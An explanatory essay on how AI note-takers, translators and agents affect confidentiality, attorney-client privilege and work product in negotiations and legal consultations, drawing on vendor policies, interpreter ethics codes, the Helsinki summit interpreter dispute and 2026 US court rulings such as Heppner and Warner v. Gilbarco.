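# AI Note-Takers, Translators and Agents in Confidential Negotiations and Privileged Conversations

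## How AI tools enter confidential conversations, and what keeps those conversations secret

AI note-takers record or transcribe a conversation and then summarise it. Some join a video call as a visible participant, and others run unseen on one person's laptop or phone. Live translators put speech into another language as people talk. AI agents read files, send messages and take other actions for a user. People now use all these tools in conversations that law or diplomacy treats as secret, such as a client's meeting with a lawyer, a medical consultation, a board's session with its advisers or a negotiation between governments. Whether such a conversation stays legally secret often depends on who else had access to it. Legislators and judges wrote most of the rules with human listeners in mind, and it is unsettled how they apply to a program or to the company that runs it (the provider).

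There are few good figures on how common AI note-takers are. The employment law firm Littler cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals in which one in five said they frequently used AI to draft notes during meetings. In the Associated Press article *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (July 2026), Bussewitz gives no count of users but treats the tools as routine, first advising readers to check for one whenever they join a meeting. Among Bussewitz's interviewees, Amy Dufrane, who runs the human-resources certification body HRCI, thinks companies should not use note-takers at all. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer at Baker Donelson, says nothing of substance until the note-taker is off, because users often don't know where the data goes and a client could lose attorney-client privilege.

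Dufrane and Daniels look for risk as part of their jobs, and other workers may be less wary. Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado surveyed 42 automotive developers for *AutoMeet* (2025), and most said they would agree to recording if the employer deleted the file after processing and used it for nothing else. But twelve gave personal or confidential data as a reason against recording, and four objected that it preserves statements nobody meant to put on record. That last objection matters a good deal in a negotiation, where people float offers they may later want to disown.

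In this invented example, a company and a foreign ministry are trying to settle a dispute over an offshore gas field, and each side has brought lawyers. The delegations meet in joint session, then each consults its lawyers in a separate room. One of the company's aides runs a transcriber on her laptop so she doesn't have to take minutes, and one of the ministry's aides follows the English through a live-translation app on his phone. Neither has told anyone. Late in the morning the company's negotiator says, "We could live with forty per cent."

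### The path of a spoken sentence

A spoken sentence first reaches a microphone. In an online meeting, the software can also capture the computer's audio output, so it picks up every participant. Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* describes an app of this kind. On a desktop computer it transcribes as people speak and keeps no audio, but on a phone it holds the audio until transcription is done. Other tools keep the recording after transcription.

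A speech-recognition model then turns the sound into text. This can happen on the user's own machine or inside the organisation. Baeuerle and colleagues, for example, ran Whisper, an open-source model, locally for data protection. Commercial apps often send the audio to a specialist firm, and Granola names Deepgram and Assembly. In the *AutoMeet* tests, the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software got wrong, ranged from 23% for one clear speaker to 65% where a presentation turned into a discussion. Better models have come out since, but mishearing "forty" as "fourteen" in a negotiation is more serious than garbling a technical term in an engineering meeting. Many note-takers also compute a voiceprint, a profile of each speaker's voice, to tell speakers apart, as a lawyer explained to Bussewitz.

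A large language model then writes the summary, and the text may pass to another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in Granola's case. The contract determines how long that company keeps it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, compared providers' terms as of September 2025. Anthropic was then moving to keep consumer conversations for five years, or for 30 days if the user opted out of training, while business customers could negotiate zero retention. An aide who pastes a transcript into a personal chatbot account falls under the consumer terms. Note-taking companies normally buy on business terms. Fireflies, which sells a meeting bot, states in its *Updates to Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* (2026) that its vendors retain no audio, transcripts or summaries after processing. Such promises are hard for customers to check, and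 a court can override them. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats and API data even where users had deleted them, though customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt.

The tool then stores the transcript and summary, usually for much longer than the audio. Granola keeps both indefinitely by default, on Amazon servers in the United States with daily backups, and caches notes on the user's device. Microsoft Teams keeps recordings and transcripts for 120 days by default, then moves them to a recycle bin for another 93 days on work accounts. An administrator can change the 120-day limit to anything from one day to no expiry.

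One employment lawyer told Bussewitz that a vendor can also keep metadata about a meeting after the content is deleted. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a customer may own the transcript while the vendor is licensed to build analytics and AI models from it and to keep it in de-identified form. Granola, for instance, may train its own models on anonymised data unless the user opts out or has an Enterprise plan. Anonymisation protects a negotiation less than it protects most meetings, because a transcript with every name removed could still reveal which gas field is in dispute.

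The number of copies is hardest to predict when the software shares notes automatically. By default, Google Meet's note-taking feature sends notes to everyone in the host's organisation who is on the calendar entry, including people who never attended, according to Google's *New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings* (2026). Arielle Patrick, a corporate adviser, told a conference that she had often seen clients lose privilege because a note-taker sent notes of a confidential meeting to a group with no lawyer in copy, Fortune (2026) reported. Her account includes no specific cases, and copying in a lawyer would not by itself make the notes privileged. But the mechanism is plausible, because the software shares notes using the invitation list, which people don't usually draw up with privilege in mind.

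Other software can read stored transcripts too. Granola offers an interface through which programs can fetch whole transcripts, and the *AutoMeet* design includes a chatbot that searches old meetings to answer employees' questions. Text is cheaper to store than video and far easier to search, as Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Bussewitz. Someone who obtains a year of transcripts can search them for a phrase such as "forty per cent" in seconds.

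### Four set-ups

A **visible meeting bot** joins the call as an extra participant, and its provider receives the conversation. The other participants can see the bot, and the host can refuse it. Microsoft warns in *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization* that such bots may store meeting data outside the organisation's control. When Teams detects a bot, it now keeps it in the lobby by default until an organiser admits it. Microsoft scheduled the general release to finish by the end of October 2026, according to its notice *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026). Microsoft also says that some bots will escape detection.

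**Capture on one participant's device** adds nothing to the call that a host could detect. Granola adds no bot, so the other participants learn of it only if the user tells them or turns on a watermark or an automatic chat message. The company leaves obtaining consent to the user. In the gas talks, using a note-taker on the single laptop could involve four companies: the note-taker's maker and its transcription, language-model and cloud-hosting providers.

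With a **feature built into the meeting platform**, everyone normally gets a notice (Google Meet shows a pencil icon on all screens), and the record stays in the host organisation's own account. The host doesn't need another vendor and has more control over the record than the other participants. According to Microsoft's *Teams meeting recording and transcript storage and permissions in OneDrive and SharePoint*, a scheduled meeting's recording goes by default to the organiser's storage, even if the organiser was absent, and outside participants have no access until the organiser shares it. In Google Meet, only people from the host's organisation can stop the note-taking. If a ministry hosts a video call with a company, the ministry ends up with the platform's only transcript of what the company offered.

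When a **model runs wholly on local hardware**, no outside provider handles the conversation. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice*, dated May 2026, describes an internal tool that transcribes conversations in the memory of an employee's device, discards the audio and transcript, and keeps only a summary on that device. The employee must notify participants and stop using the tool if one objects. Secrecy then depends on the employee's device and conduct. A thief can still take the summary, the employee can forward it, and a court can order its production.

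Data stored on a device can still be processed elsewhere. Plaud, which makes pocket-sized recorders, says in its *AI Data Usage Transparency Policy* that data stays on the user's device unless cloud sync is on, but the company uses outside AI providers for its AI features.

### How a tool goes unnoticed

A faculty member at Carleton College in Minnesota did not learn that the note-taker Otter had been in a Google Meet call until a transcript arrived by email. Nobody present had knowingly started it. In *An Uninvited Guest*, Vosburg (2026) tried to reproduce this but could not, because in his tests the bot announced itself and needed the host's approval. He suspects that an old permission was the cause. If a user once connected a calendar to Otter, perhaps for a trial, a bot may still try to join every meeting on that calendar long afterwards. However, Otter's browser extension and web recorder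 both let Vosburg record calls without notifying anyone else.

Some tools also spread from one participant to the next. The note-taker Read AI invites people who want to see a meeting summary to sign up, and it may then join their own meetings. UT Dallas' *Read.ai Removal*, a university help page, says it does so even if the user is absent or doesn't know it is on. Read AI disagrees mainly about who is to blame. It says, in effect, that users choose this during sign-up, though it acknowledges that some complete the process without remembering it.

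Default settings on the big platforms can also start note-taking, as when an administrator sets Google's notes to turn on automatically for certain meetings. Granola starts only when the user clicks, but it may keep transcribing if the user forgets to end the session. In the gas talks, perhaps the worst ordinary accident would be that the company's team carries its laptops next door during a break and the tool transcribes the lawyers' frank view of the case.

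The social norm for AI note-takers does not yet cover all of these routes. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents an AI agent that speaks in meetings, follows what it describes as the norm, under which the tool announces itself and joining the meeting counts as consent. This can work when the bot is visible, but not when a phone records silently. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) surveys the class actions against Granola, Otter and Fireflies. Granola's chief executive, Chris Pedregal, told Platformer that he expects transcription to become the default at work, with people asking to be left out.

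### Five kinds of secrecy

People say "confidential" of several protections that work differently. For privilege and work product the table gives the US position in outline.

| Protection | Who owes it | Who can enforce it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | A professional, an employee, or anyone who signed a confidentiality agreement | The client, employer or other party; for professionals, also a licensing body | Consent of the person who confided; a legal order can compel a particular disclosure |
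| Privilege | No one in particular: it is a right to refuse disclosure to a court or opponent | The client, or the lawyer on the client's behalf | Waiver, usually through disclosure to a third party |
| Work product | The opponent, who may not demand material prepared for litigation | The party or its lawyer | Disclosure to the opponent, or in a way that makes the opponent likely to get it; a court may also order production of factual material for substantial need |
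| Data-protection rights | Organisations that collect or process personal data | The person the data describes, and a regulator | Deletion or true anonymisation of the data |
| State secrecy | Officials and others whom secrecy law binds | The state, through discipline or prosecution | Declassification by an authorised official; a leak does not end it |

Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The company can refuse to produce its letter to counsel about the size of the gas reserves, but an opponent can still ask how large the reserves are. Privilege also extends beyond lawyers. DarrowEverett's *Before You Hit 'Record'* lists communications with doctors, with spouses and, in some US states, between reporters and their sources.

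These protections belong to different people and end in different ways, so one recording can breach one of them while leaving another intact. A New York lawyer who secretly records a client breaks the profession's ethics rules, even though state law requires only one party's consent, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*. If the file never leaves the lawyer's office, privilege should survive. A client who types the lawyer's advice into a chatbot breaches no duty, because the client is free to share it, but privilege may be lost. TaxProf Blog's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* reports that two US judges reached different results on litigants' chatbot transcripts in February 2026.

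In the gas talks, "we could live with forty per cent" was never privileged, because the negotiator said it to the other side. Any confidentiality agreement between the parties protects it, as do rules that restrict the use of settlement offers as evidence. Using the aide's transcriber may well breach the agreement, but it cannot waive a privilege that did not exist. If the transcriber keeps running in the private room, privilege is at stake, and the ministry's lawyers could argue that the provider was a third party. Counsel's written assessment of the case, prepared for litigation, is at less risk when it passes through the same software, because giving a document to a provider is quite different from giving it to the opponent.

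If the minister's bottom line is classified, the ministry's aide may break secrecy law by running a whispered instruction about it through the translation app, even if the provider deletes the words at once and nobody reads them. Data-protection rights don't depend on secrecy. Illinois law, for example, requires written notice and informed consent before anyone collects a voiceprint, so under a similar law the company's negotiator could have a claim over a recording in which he says only "good morning."

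## Interpreters and assistants: the people the rules already let in

A client who speaks no English needs an interpreter to consult an English-speaking lawyer. Two presidents without a common language need at least one too, and that person hears everything they tell each other. If any third party's presence ended confidentiality, these people could never talk privately. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies therefore made exceptions for interpreters and assistants, and much of the argument about AI tools is over whether those exceptions also cover these tools.

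### The accountant as interpreter

The leading American case is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York. Kovel was a former tax agent who worked as an accountant at a law firm. A grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, Hopps, and prosecutors asked Kovel why Hopps had sent him a statement of assets and liabilities. Kovel refused to answer, citing attorney-client privilege. The trial judge told him that a non-lawyer had no privilege and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

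On appeal, Kovel argued that anything a client told a law firm's employee was privileged, and the government argued that nothing a client told an accountant ever could be. Judge Friendly rejected both positions. He began by noting that few lawyers could practise without secretaries, messengers and file clerks, so the privilege has to cover them. He then imagined a client who speaks only a foreign language. The lawyer might send the client to an interpreter for a literal translation. A lawyer who knows a little of the language might keep a more fluent employee in the room, or the client might bring someone to do that job. Or the lawyer might have a fluent non-lawyer interview the client and summarise the conversation. Friendly saw no good reason to protect some of these conversations and not the others.

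Accounting, he went on, is a foreign language to many lawyers. An accountant who helps a lawyer follow the client's tax story is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation, so having one present doesn't destroy the privilege. The client can even talk to the accountant without the lawyer there, if the lawyer has arranged it. But the client must be speaking in confidence, to get legal advice from the lawyer. There is no privilege if the client wants accounting work or the accountant's own advice, or talks to a personal accountant first and takes the same matter to a lawyer later. Friendly conceded that this line might look arbitrary, and said trial judges could scarcely leave such cases to computers.

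The court sent the case back without deciding whether Kovel had been right to keep silent, because nobody had established how Hopps came to be dealing with Kovel rather than one of the firm's lawyers. Lawyers now use the term "Kovel agent" for a non-lawyer whose help a lawyer needs to advise a client.

The same court set a limit in *United States v. Ackert* (1999). Goldman Sachs had pitched Paramount an investment meant to reduce its tax bill, and Paramount's tax counsel went back to one of the bankers, David Ackert, several times to understand the deal. Seven years later the tax authorities wanted to question Ackert, and Paramount claimed privilege. The judges assumed that the talks had helped counsel give legal advice, but still ruled against Paramount because Ackert had supplied information that Paramount did not have, rather than translating or explaining what Paramount told its lawyer.

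On this reasoning, an AI tool's status depends on what it does. Suppose the ministry in the gas talks has hired foreign counsel, and a translation app relays the minister's words to them in the private room. The app is doing the job of Friendly's literal interpreter. A transcriber that types up the minister's account is closer to a secretary. An AI agent that finds the sale prices of neighbouring gas fields and gives them to counsel looks more like Ackert. A company officer who asks a chatbot whether the contract is enforceable wants the chatbot's advice, not a lawyer's. However, the judge in *United States v. Heppner*, one of the February 2026 chatbot rulings, suggested that *Kovel* might apply if a lawyer had directed the client to use the tool. One product can do all these jobs within an hour, which will make the line even harder to apply than Friendly expected.

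### Interpreter statutes and codes of conduct

*Kovel* did not turn on whether the helper had sworn an oath, held a licence or kept notes. Those requirements come from elsewhere.

Some US states address interpreters in their evidence law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Language interpreter's privilege*, an interpreter's presence does not waive a privilege that otherwise exists, and the interpreter may not disclose the conversation without the express consent of whoever holds that privilege. The protection depends on an existing privilege, so it does not cover two business partners who talk through an interpreter with no lawyer, doctor or other privileged listener involved.

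Illinois gives more protection to people who use an interpreter for the deaf and hard of hearing. The state's separate section on these interpreters treats the interpreter as a "conduit" and bars anyone from using a subpoena to make the interpreter reveal a conversation between a hearing person and a deaf person, unless everyone involved consents in writing. One of the exceptions lets the interpreter disclose a planned crime or harmful act when necessary to protect someone from a clear and imminent risk of serious harm.

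Wisconsin's law on interpreters for persons with language difficulties lets anyone entitled to claim the underlying privilege stop the interpreter from disclosing the conversation. The interpreter can also claim the privilege, but only on that person's behalf. Licensed interpreters must also keep any confidential conversation secret unless all parties consent or a court finds disclosure necessary for the administration of justice.

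Both Illinois sections describe an interpreter as "a person" who aids communication, so they may not cover a translation program. Legal definitions of "person" often include companies, so the program's provider could try to argue that it is the interpreter. It would then owe the interpreter's duty not to disclose, which it may not want. If the argument failed, the client could still rely on *Kovel*, so falling outside the statute would not by itself end the privilege.

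Legislators may not have noticed the gap. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025) would have let courts use AI translation "in lieu of" an interpreter, but it left the interpreter-privilege section unchanged. A defendant speaking privately to counsel through the court's software would have had less certain protection than one with a human interpreter. The bill stalled, but according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026), a similar one was still before the legislature in March 2026, with an amendment to keep AI out of cases involving violent crime.

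Professional codes bind the interpreter more directly. Contract interpreters in US federal courts become officers of the court when they are sworn in. The Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, which sets out the federal standards, bars them from publicly discussing a case they worked on, even if nothing about it is confidential. They must disclose conflicts of interest and may not do anything beyond interpreting or translating. California's *Rule 2.890. Professional conduct for interpreters* forbids interpreters to disclose privileged communications between lawyer and client "to any person". Under the Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure* (2021), interpreters take an oath and may not profit from confidential information. According to the Indiana commentary, there is no attorney-client privilege when the lawyer is out of the room, and a court may make the interpreter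 reveal what the client said. Interpreters should therefore avoid being alone with the client.

The main code for conference interpreters, who work at summits and international negotiations, is the *Code of professional ethics* (2014, 2018 version) of AIIC, the International Association of Conference Interpreters. Article 2 binds members to "the strictest secrecy" towards everyone about anything they learn at a gathering closed to the public. Members may take no personal gain from confidential information, and a disciplinary committee must penalize breaches. This duty is wider than the derivative statutes because it covers a trade negotiation as fully as a legal consultation. But it binds only members of a private association, and it can't stop a court or a parliament from demanding testimony.

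### The Helsinki interpreter

Members of the US Congress came close to testing that in 2018. On 16 July President Trump and President Putin met in Helsinki for about two hours with only their interpreters present. The American interpreter was Marina Gross of the State Department. Russian officials afterwards spoke of "verbal agreements" that US officials did not confirm (Segal, 2018, *Lawmakers want Trump's interpreter to testify. That might be unethical*, PBS). Several Democrats wanted Gross to testify or hand over her notes.

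Three days after the summit, Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, moved to subpoena her for a closed session. The chairman ruled the motion out of order because the committee was holding a hearing about China. After a short recess, he let Schiff offer it again, and the Republican majority voted 11 to 6 to set it aside, according to the television station ABC11 (2018).

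The question came back once Democrats controlled the House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump has concealed details of his face-to-face encounters with Putin* (2019), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reported that Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after an earlier meeting with Putin in Hamburg and told the interpreter not to discuss the meeting with other officials. Officials learned from the interpreter only that Putin had denied interfering in the US election and that Trump had answered, "I believe you."

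In March 2019, three committee chairmen asked to interview any "linguists, translators or interpreters" who had listened to the two presidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House rejects request for Trump, Putin communications* (2019). The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, refused. His letter from the White House (2019) relied on the president's constitutional control of foreign relations and on executive privilege, the president's right to withhold certain communications from Congress, but did not claim that interpreters have a privilege of their own. A party-line vote and then a claim of presidential power kept the interpreters from testifying, and no court ruled on whether an interpreter may refuse to testify.

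Interpreters' associations argued for a broader principle. AIIC said that nobody should oblige interpreters to testify, calling this a "cardinal principle applied worldwide since WWII", Global News reported. NAJIT's *Statement* (2018), from the US court interpreters' association, argued that interpreters are an extension of the parties, that only the parties can waive secrecy, and that Congress should question the principals if it questions anyone. NAJIT also compared the interpreter's position to a priest's or a lawyer's. As a description of American law, this goes too far, because the Illinois language statute protects only what is already privileged and Indiana warns its interpreters that they may have to talk.

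The practical argument is better. Dimitry Zarechnak, who interpreted for Reagan at summits with Gorbachev, asked what foreign leader would want to meet a president whose interpreter might later have to tell Congress about it. He also told ABC News that Nixon and Kissinger had relied on the Soviet side's interpreters, he supposed for secrecy. If that was the reason, they were more afraid of what their own government would learn than of what Moscow would, and a subpoena for Gross might well have pushed later presidents to do the same. David Phillips of Columbia University acknowledged to Segal that there would be long-term drawbacks, but thought it worse for a president to make security commitments that Congress knew nothing about.

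Gross may also have had little to tell them. Laura Burian, who trains interpreters, explains in The Conversation's *Trump's interpreters for Putin meetings face ethical dilemma* that interpreters' notes are symbols and fragments meant to prompt short-term memory, and that interpreters may struggle to recall exact words even a few hours later. Harry Obst, who interpreted for seven presidents, said interpreters often destroy their notes after writing the official memorandum of the conversation. That memorandum can be detailed. Zarechnak's account of a 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev meeting in Geneva includes his guess at why Gorbachev had answered before hearing the translation. But the government controlled the account and kept it classified for 15 years.

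If Trump had used a commercial translation program that stored its output, Schiff could have subpoenaed the provider for a transcript of both men's words. The White House could still have made Cipollone's argument, since it covers the president's communications no matter who translates them. But it would have been trying to protect a near-verbatim record held by a private company.

### Five conditions, applied to an AI translator

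The cases, the codes and the arguments over Helsinki suggest five conditions for an acceptable interpreter, though no court or statute sets out a single list. The interpreter's help must be necessary. The interpreter must owe a personal duty of secrecy, face sanctions for breaking it, and have no interest in the content. The notes must be sparse or soon destroyed.

An AI translator can meet the necessity condition about as well as a person can, because a minister and foreign counsel who share no language need one or the other. *Kovel* doesn't demand strict necessity, since Friendly would have protected a fluent helper even where the lawyer understood some of what the client said. The ministry's aide in the joint session has a weaker case if a human interpreter is already there and he uses the app only so that he doesn't have to listen to her. Accuracy also matters, because a bad translation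 may not help anyone understand the client. An opponent of the Wisconsin bill cited Stanford research in which AI had translated "trial" as "test". Current models may do much better, but a lawyer who relies on one has to know that it works for the language and subject at hand.

The personal duty is harder to transfer to software, which can't take an oath. The nearest substitute is a contract with the provider, and a negotiated one with a strict confidentiality clause could come close to an interpreter's duty. But the aide's phone app probably runs on standard consumer terms between him and the provider. The company across the table is not a party to those terms, and the ministry may not be either. An AIIC interpreter owes secrecy "towards all persons", so both delegations can rely on the same promise.

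Interpreters and AI providers face different sanctions for breaching confidentiality. An interpreter can lose a licence, a career and, in government work, a security clearance, while a provider's employee is unlikely to lose a profession over a badly configured server. But a large provider has a reputation with many customers to protect and, unless its terms cap its liability, can pay damages that a freelance interpreter could not. It is unclear how often anyone disciplines interpreters, so this comparison may make them look more accountable than they are.

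The best argument for allowing AI is that it has no personal interest in the conversation. The codes ban personal gain and conflicts of interest because human interpreters could buy shares on what they hear, do a friend a favour or gossip. An AI provider, however, does have an interest in the content if it uses customers' conversations to improve its products, as Granola's default terms allow with anonymised data. An interpreter who did something comparable, such as selling a phrasebook compiled from closed meetings, would break AIIC's rule against any personal gain. A provider that neither trains on the conversations nor keeps them would satisfy the rule, arguably better than an interpreter, who can't help remembering what was said.

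Most current products do worst on records. A human interpreter's notes are nearly useless to anyone else, and memory fades. An AI translator usually turns speech into text as a step in translating it, and if it saves that text, anyone can read, search and forward the copy years later. The provider may also hold the conversations of thousands of other customers, so one breach could expose far more than one indiscreet interpreter could. However, software doesn't have to keep anything. A program that runs on the ministry's own laptop and deletes each sentence after translating it leaves less behind than an interpreter, who will remember some of what was said.

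These conditions are not independent, and I don't think an AI translator needs to meet all five separately. Interpreters need oaths and penalties largely because they leave knowing what was said. If a program runs locally and keeps nothing, there is no outsider to bind, and the duty falls on the officials who chose and configured it. If the words go to a provider, someone outside the room can hold them, so the client needs from the provider what it would have asked of an interpreter: an enforceable promise of secrecy, no use of the content, and prompt deletion. The main weakness of this argument is that customers can seldom check whether the provider deleted the content. They can't check an interpreter's discretion either, but a provider's failure can expose many conversations at once, while an interpreter's exposes one at a time.

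### What interpreters think of AI

Interpreters' associations mostly oppose replacing their members with machines. AIIC calls AI "just a tool, not a replacement" in *M.A.S.T.E.R. the Message, not the Code*, its publicity campaign for human interpreters. The International Federation of Translators (FIT) firmly opposes replacing people with unsupervised machine interpreting because of the risk of error and the damage to the profession's role. EULITA, the European association for legal interpreters and translators, wants no AI translation in courtrooms or other legal settings unless a qualified professional checks the result.

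The associations have an obvious stake in this. A July 2026 post on the blog of the American Translators Association's interpreters (ATA Interpreters Division, *Speaking Up*, 2026) calls AI interpreting a "sometimes threatening" challenge to the profession. The associations may still be right, and they know better than most people how interpreting fails, but their stake is a reason to look for views from people with less to lose. Fantinuoli, a researcher at the University of Mainz who describes machine interpreting as "agency without intelligence", takes the more conditional view that there may still be compelling reasons to prefer a human in some contexts.

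FIT and EULITA put accuracy first, but ensuring accuracy can reduce secrecy. If a professional has to check the machine's output in a confidential meeting, a human is again listening, in addition to whatever record the software keeps.

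## Is the AI a tool or a third party? Attorney-client privilege and work product

Unlike an interpreter, who carries a client's words to a lawyer, a chatbot often receives them with no lawyer involved. People under investigation or suing an employer ask chatbots how strong their case is, and some later show the answers to counsel. In 2026, US judges began to rule on whether an opponent may read those exchanges. One judge treated the AI's provider as a third party, while another called ChatGPT a tool. The judges were mainly applying different protections, which explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

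### What each protection requires

In federal court, attorney-client privilege protects a communication between a client and a lawyer only if they intended to keep it confidential, did so, and were communicating to get or give legal advice. Judges read these requirements narrowly because every successful claim keeps relevant evidence out of the case.

Work product protection doesn't require a communication. In civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) to protect lawyers' files, and some courts refused to extend it to anyone else. A 1970 amendment made the rule cover a party's own preparation.

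Work-product protection also survives many disclosures that would end attorney-client privilege. It exists to stop one side from taking advantage of the other's preparation, and showing a draft to a friend doesn't help the opponent.

### Heppner: a defendant consults Claude

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided whether exchanges with a public AI platform about a criminal investigation are protected. He believed he was the first judge in the country to do so. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on defence strategy and on what he might argue. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents searched his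 home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had given Claude information he learned from them, had made the documents to get their advice, and had later shared the contents with them. JD Supra's *A.I. Documents Deemed Not Privileged* quotes the prosecutors' reply that Claude has no law degree and owes its users no duty of loyalty or confidentiality. Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February and gave written reasons a week later. He found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of the elements of privilege.

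On the first element, Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had argued that prompting an AI is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not create a privilege either. This seems right, because if Heppner had typed the same reports in an online document, he would still have needed some connection to a lawyer to claim privilege.

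On confidentiality, Rakoff relied mostly on Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited a January 2026 order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the same litigation that produced the 2025 order to preserve chats. In the January order, another judge of the same court found that ChatGPT users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily share with OpenAI and that it keeps in the normal course of business. But that dispute was over whether the copyright plaintiffs could have 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Even if users have only a weak interest in anonymised logs, it does not follow that a named defendant has no confidentiality in notes about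 his own defence.

Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of the exchanges, was perhaps a closer call. Since counsel had not directed Heppner to use Claude, Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted Claude's disclaimer that it does not give any. This is probably the weakest of his reasons, because a disclaimer is poor evidence of what a user wanted. He added that if counsel had directed the work, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a Kovel agent. Lawyers have given that remark a lot of weight, although it was an aside about facts that were not before him.

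Heppner's lawyers also suggested in passing that some documents contained advice they had given him. Rakoff answered in a footnote that, if so, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing the advice with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. This may be the most important part of the opinion for ordinary clients, because it covers advice that was privileged to begin with, and many clients paste a lawyer's letter into a chatbot to get a plain-English version. Rakoff did not explain how far such a waiver would go, for instance whether prosecutors could then demand the lawyer's own copy of the letter.

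The work-product claim failed because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff acknowledged that a magistrate judge in his district had protected materials that a party had prepared on its own initiative in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), but he disagreed with that ruling. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of his decision surprising. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites another recent ruling from the same district, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, which upheld a work-product claim in a civil case.

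How the government got the documents also mattered. Under a federal criminal rule, prosecutors can't use pretrial discovery to obtain reports that a defendant makes for the defence. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized these documents under a warrant. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what happens when prosecutors request a defendant's chats in discovery.

### Warner and Morgan: litigants without lawyers

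On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. (Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts.) Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against Gilbarco and had used ChatGPT to prepare. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

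Patti first denied the demand because it came too late. Discovery had closed on 5 December 2025, and Gilbarco filed its motion on 23 December. As an alternative ground, he held that a self-represented litigant can claim work-product protection and that Warner had not waived it by using ChatGPT, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in ..."

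That sentence has become the best-known part of the order, but Patti hardly needed it. Even if OpenAI is a third party, it isn't Gilbarco, and nothing suggested it would give Warner's chats to Gilbarco. An AI program can still put someone else's secrets at risk when it is a tool for the person using it, and the court did not think AI tools were harmless. *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (Berman, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the court had barred anyone from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform.

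Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell reached a similar result seven weeks later in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Archie Morgan, who was also suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, had apparently put some of V2X's confidential documents into an AI tool. The company wanted to know which tool, but Morgan argued that even its name was work product.

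Judge Braswell held that Rule 26 protects a self-represented party's preparation with AI, relying on the word "party" in the rule and on the history of the 1970 amendment. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is his own advocate. She still required Morgan, the self-represented party, to name the AI tool he had used, because he had not shown how its name would reveal his strategy and V2X had good reason to ask.

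She also rejected the idea that a consumer AI provider's data collection ends all expectation of privacy. She noted that Google can access millions of people's messages, yet nobody thinks every Gmail user has given up confidentiality. She thought the argument for privacy might be even stronger with chatbots, which simulate empathy and encourage people to disclose a lot. That last point is less convincing, because it explains why people confide in chatbots without showing that they are right to expect secrecy.

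The waiver rule gives Braswell's decision a firmer basis. She considered it highly unlikely that an opponent would get the chats without legal process to compel their disclosure. An opponent can try a subpoena, but if that possibility were enough for waiver, a litigant would lose protection for almost anything stored with an outside company.

### Tate and Fontainebleau: examining the chats

In June 2026, a state court, like federal courts before it, ruled on whether AI conversations can be work product. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which Judge Grant Dorfman privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld. He ruled that a non-lawyer's conversations can be work product under Texas rules if the person prepared them in anticipation of litigation. His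 ruling was a minute entry, a short note on the court's docket, so it may not give other judges much reasoning to follow.

The Fontainebleau, a Miami Beach hotel, is suing the rabbi and media personality Shmuley Boteach for defamation, and Boteach tried to withhold all his communications with AI platforms. According to a law firm's tracker of such rulings (Crowell, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida held in October 2026 that Rule 26 can protect material a party prepares on an outside AI platform, even without counsel's direction. But the judge required Boteach to claim that protection document by document, with evidence that he had prepared each one for litigation.

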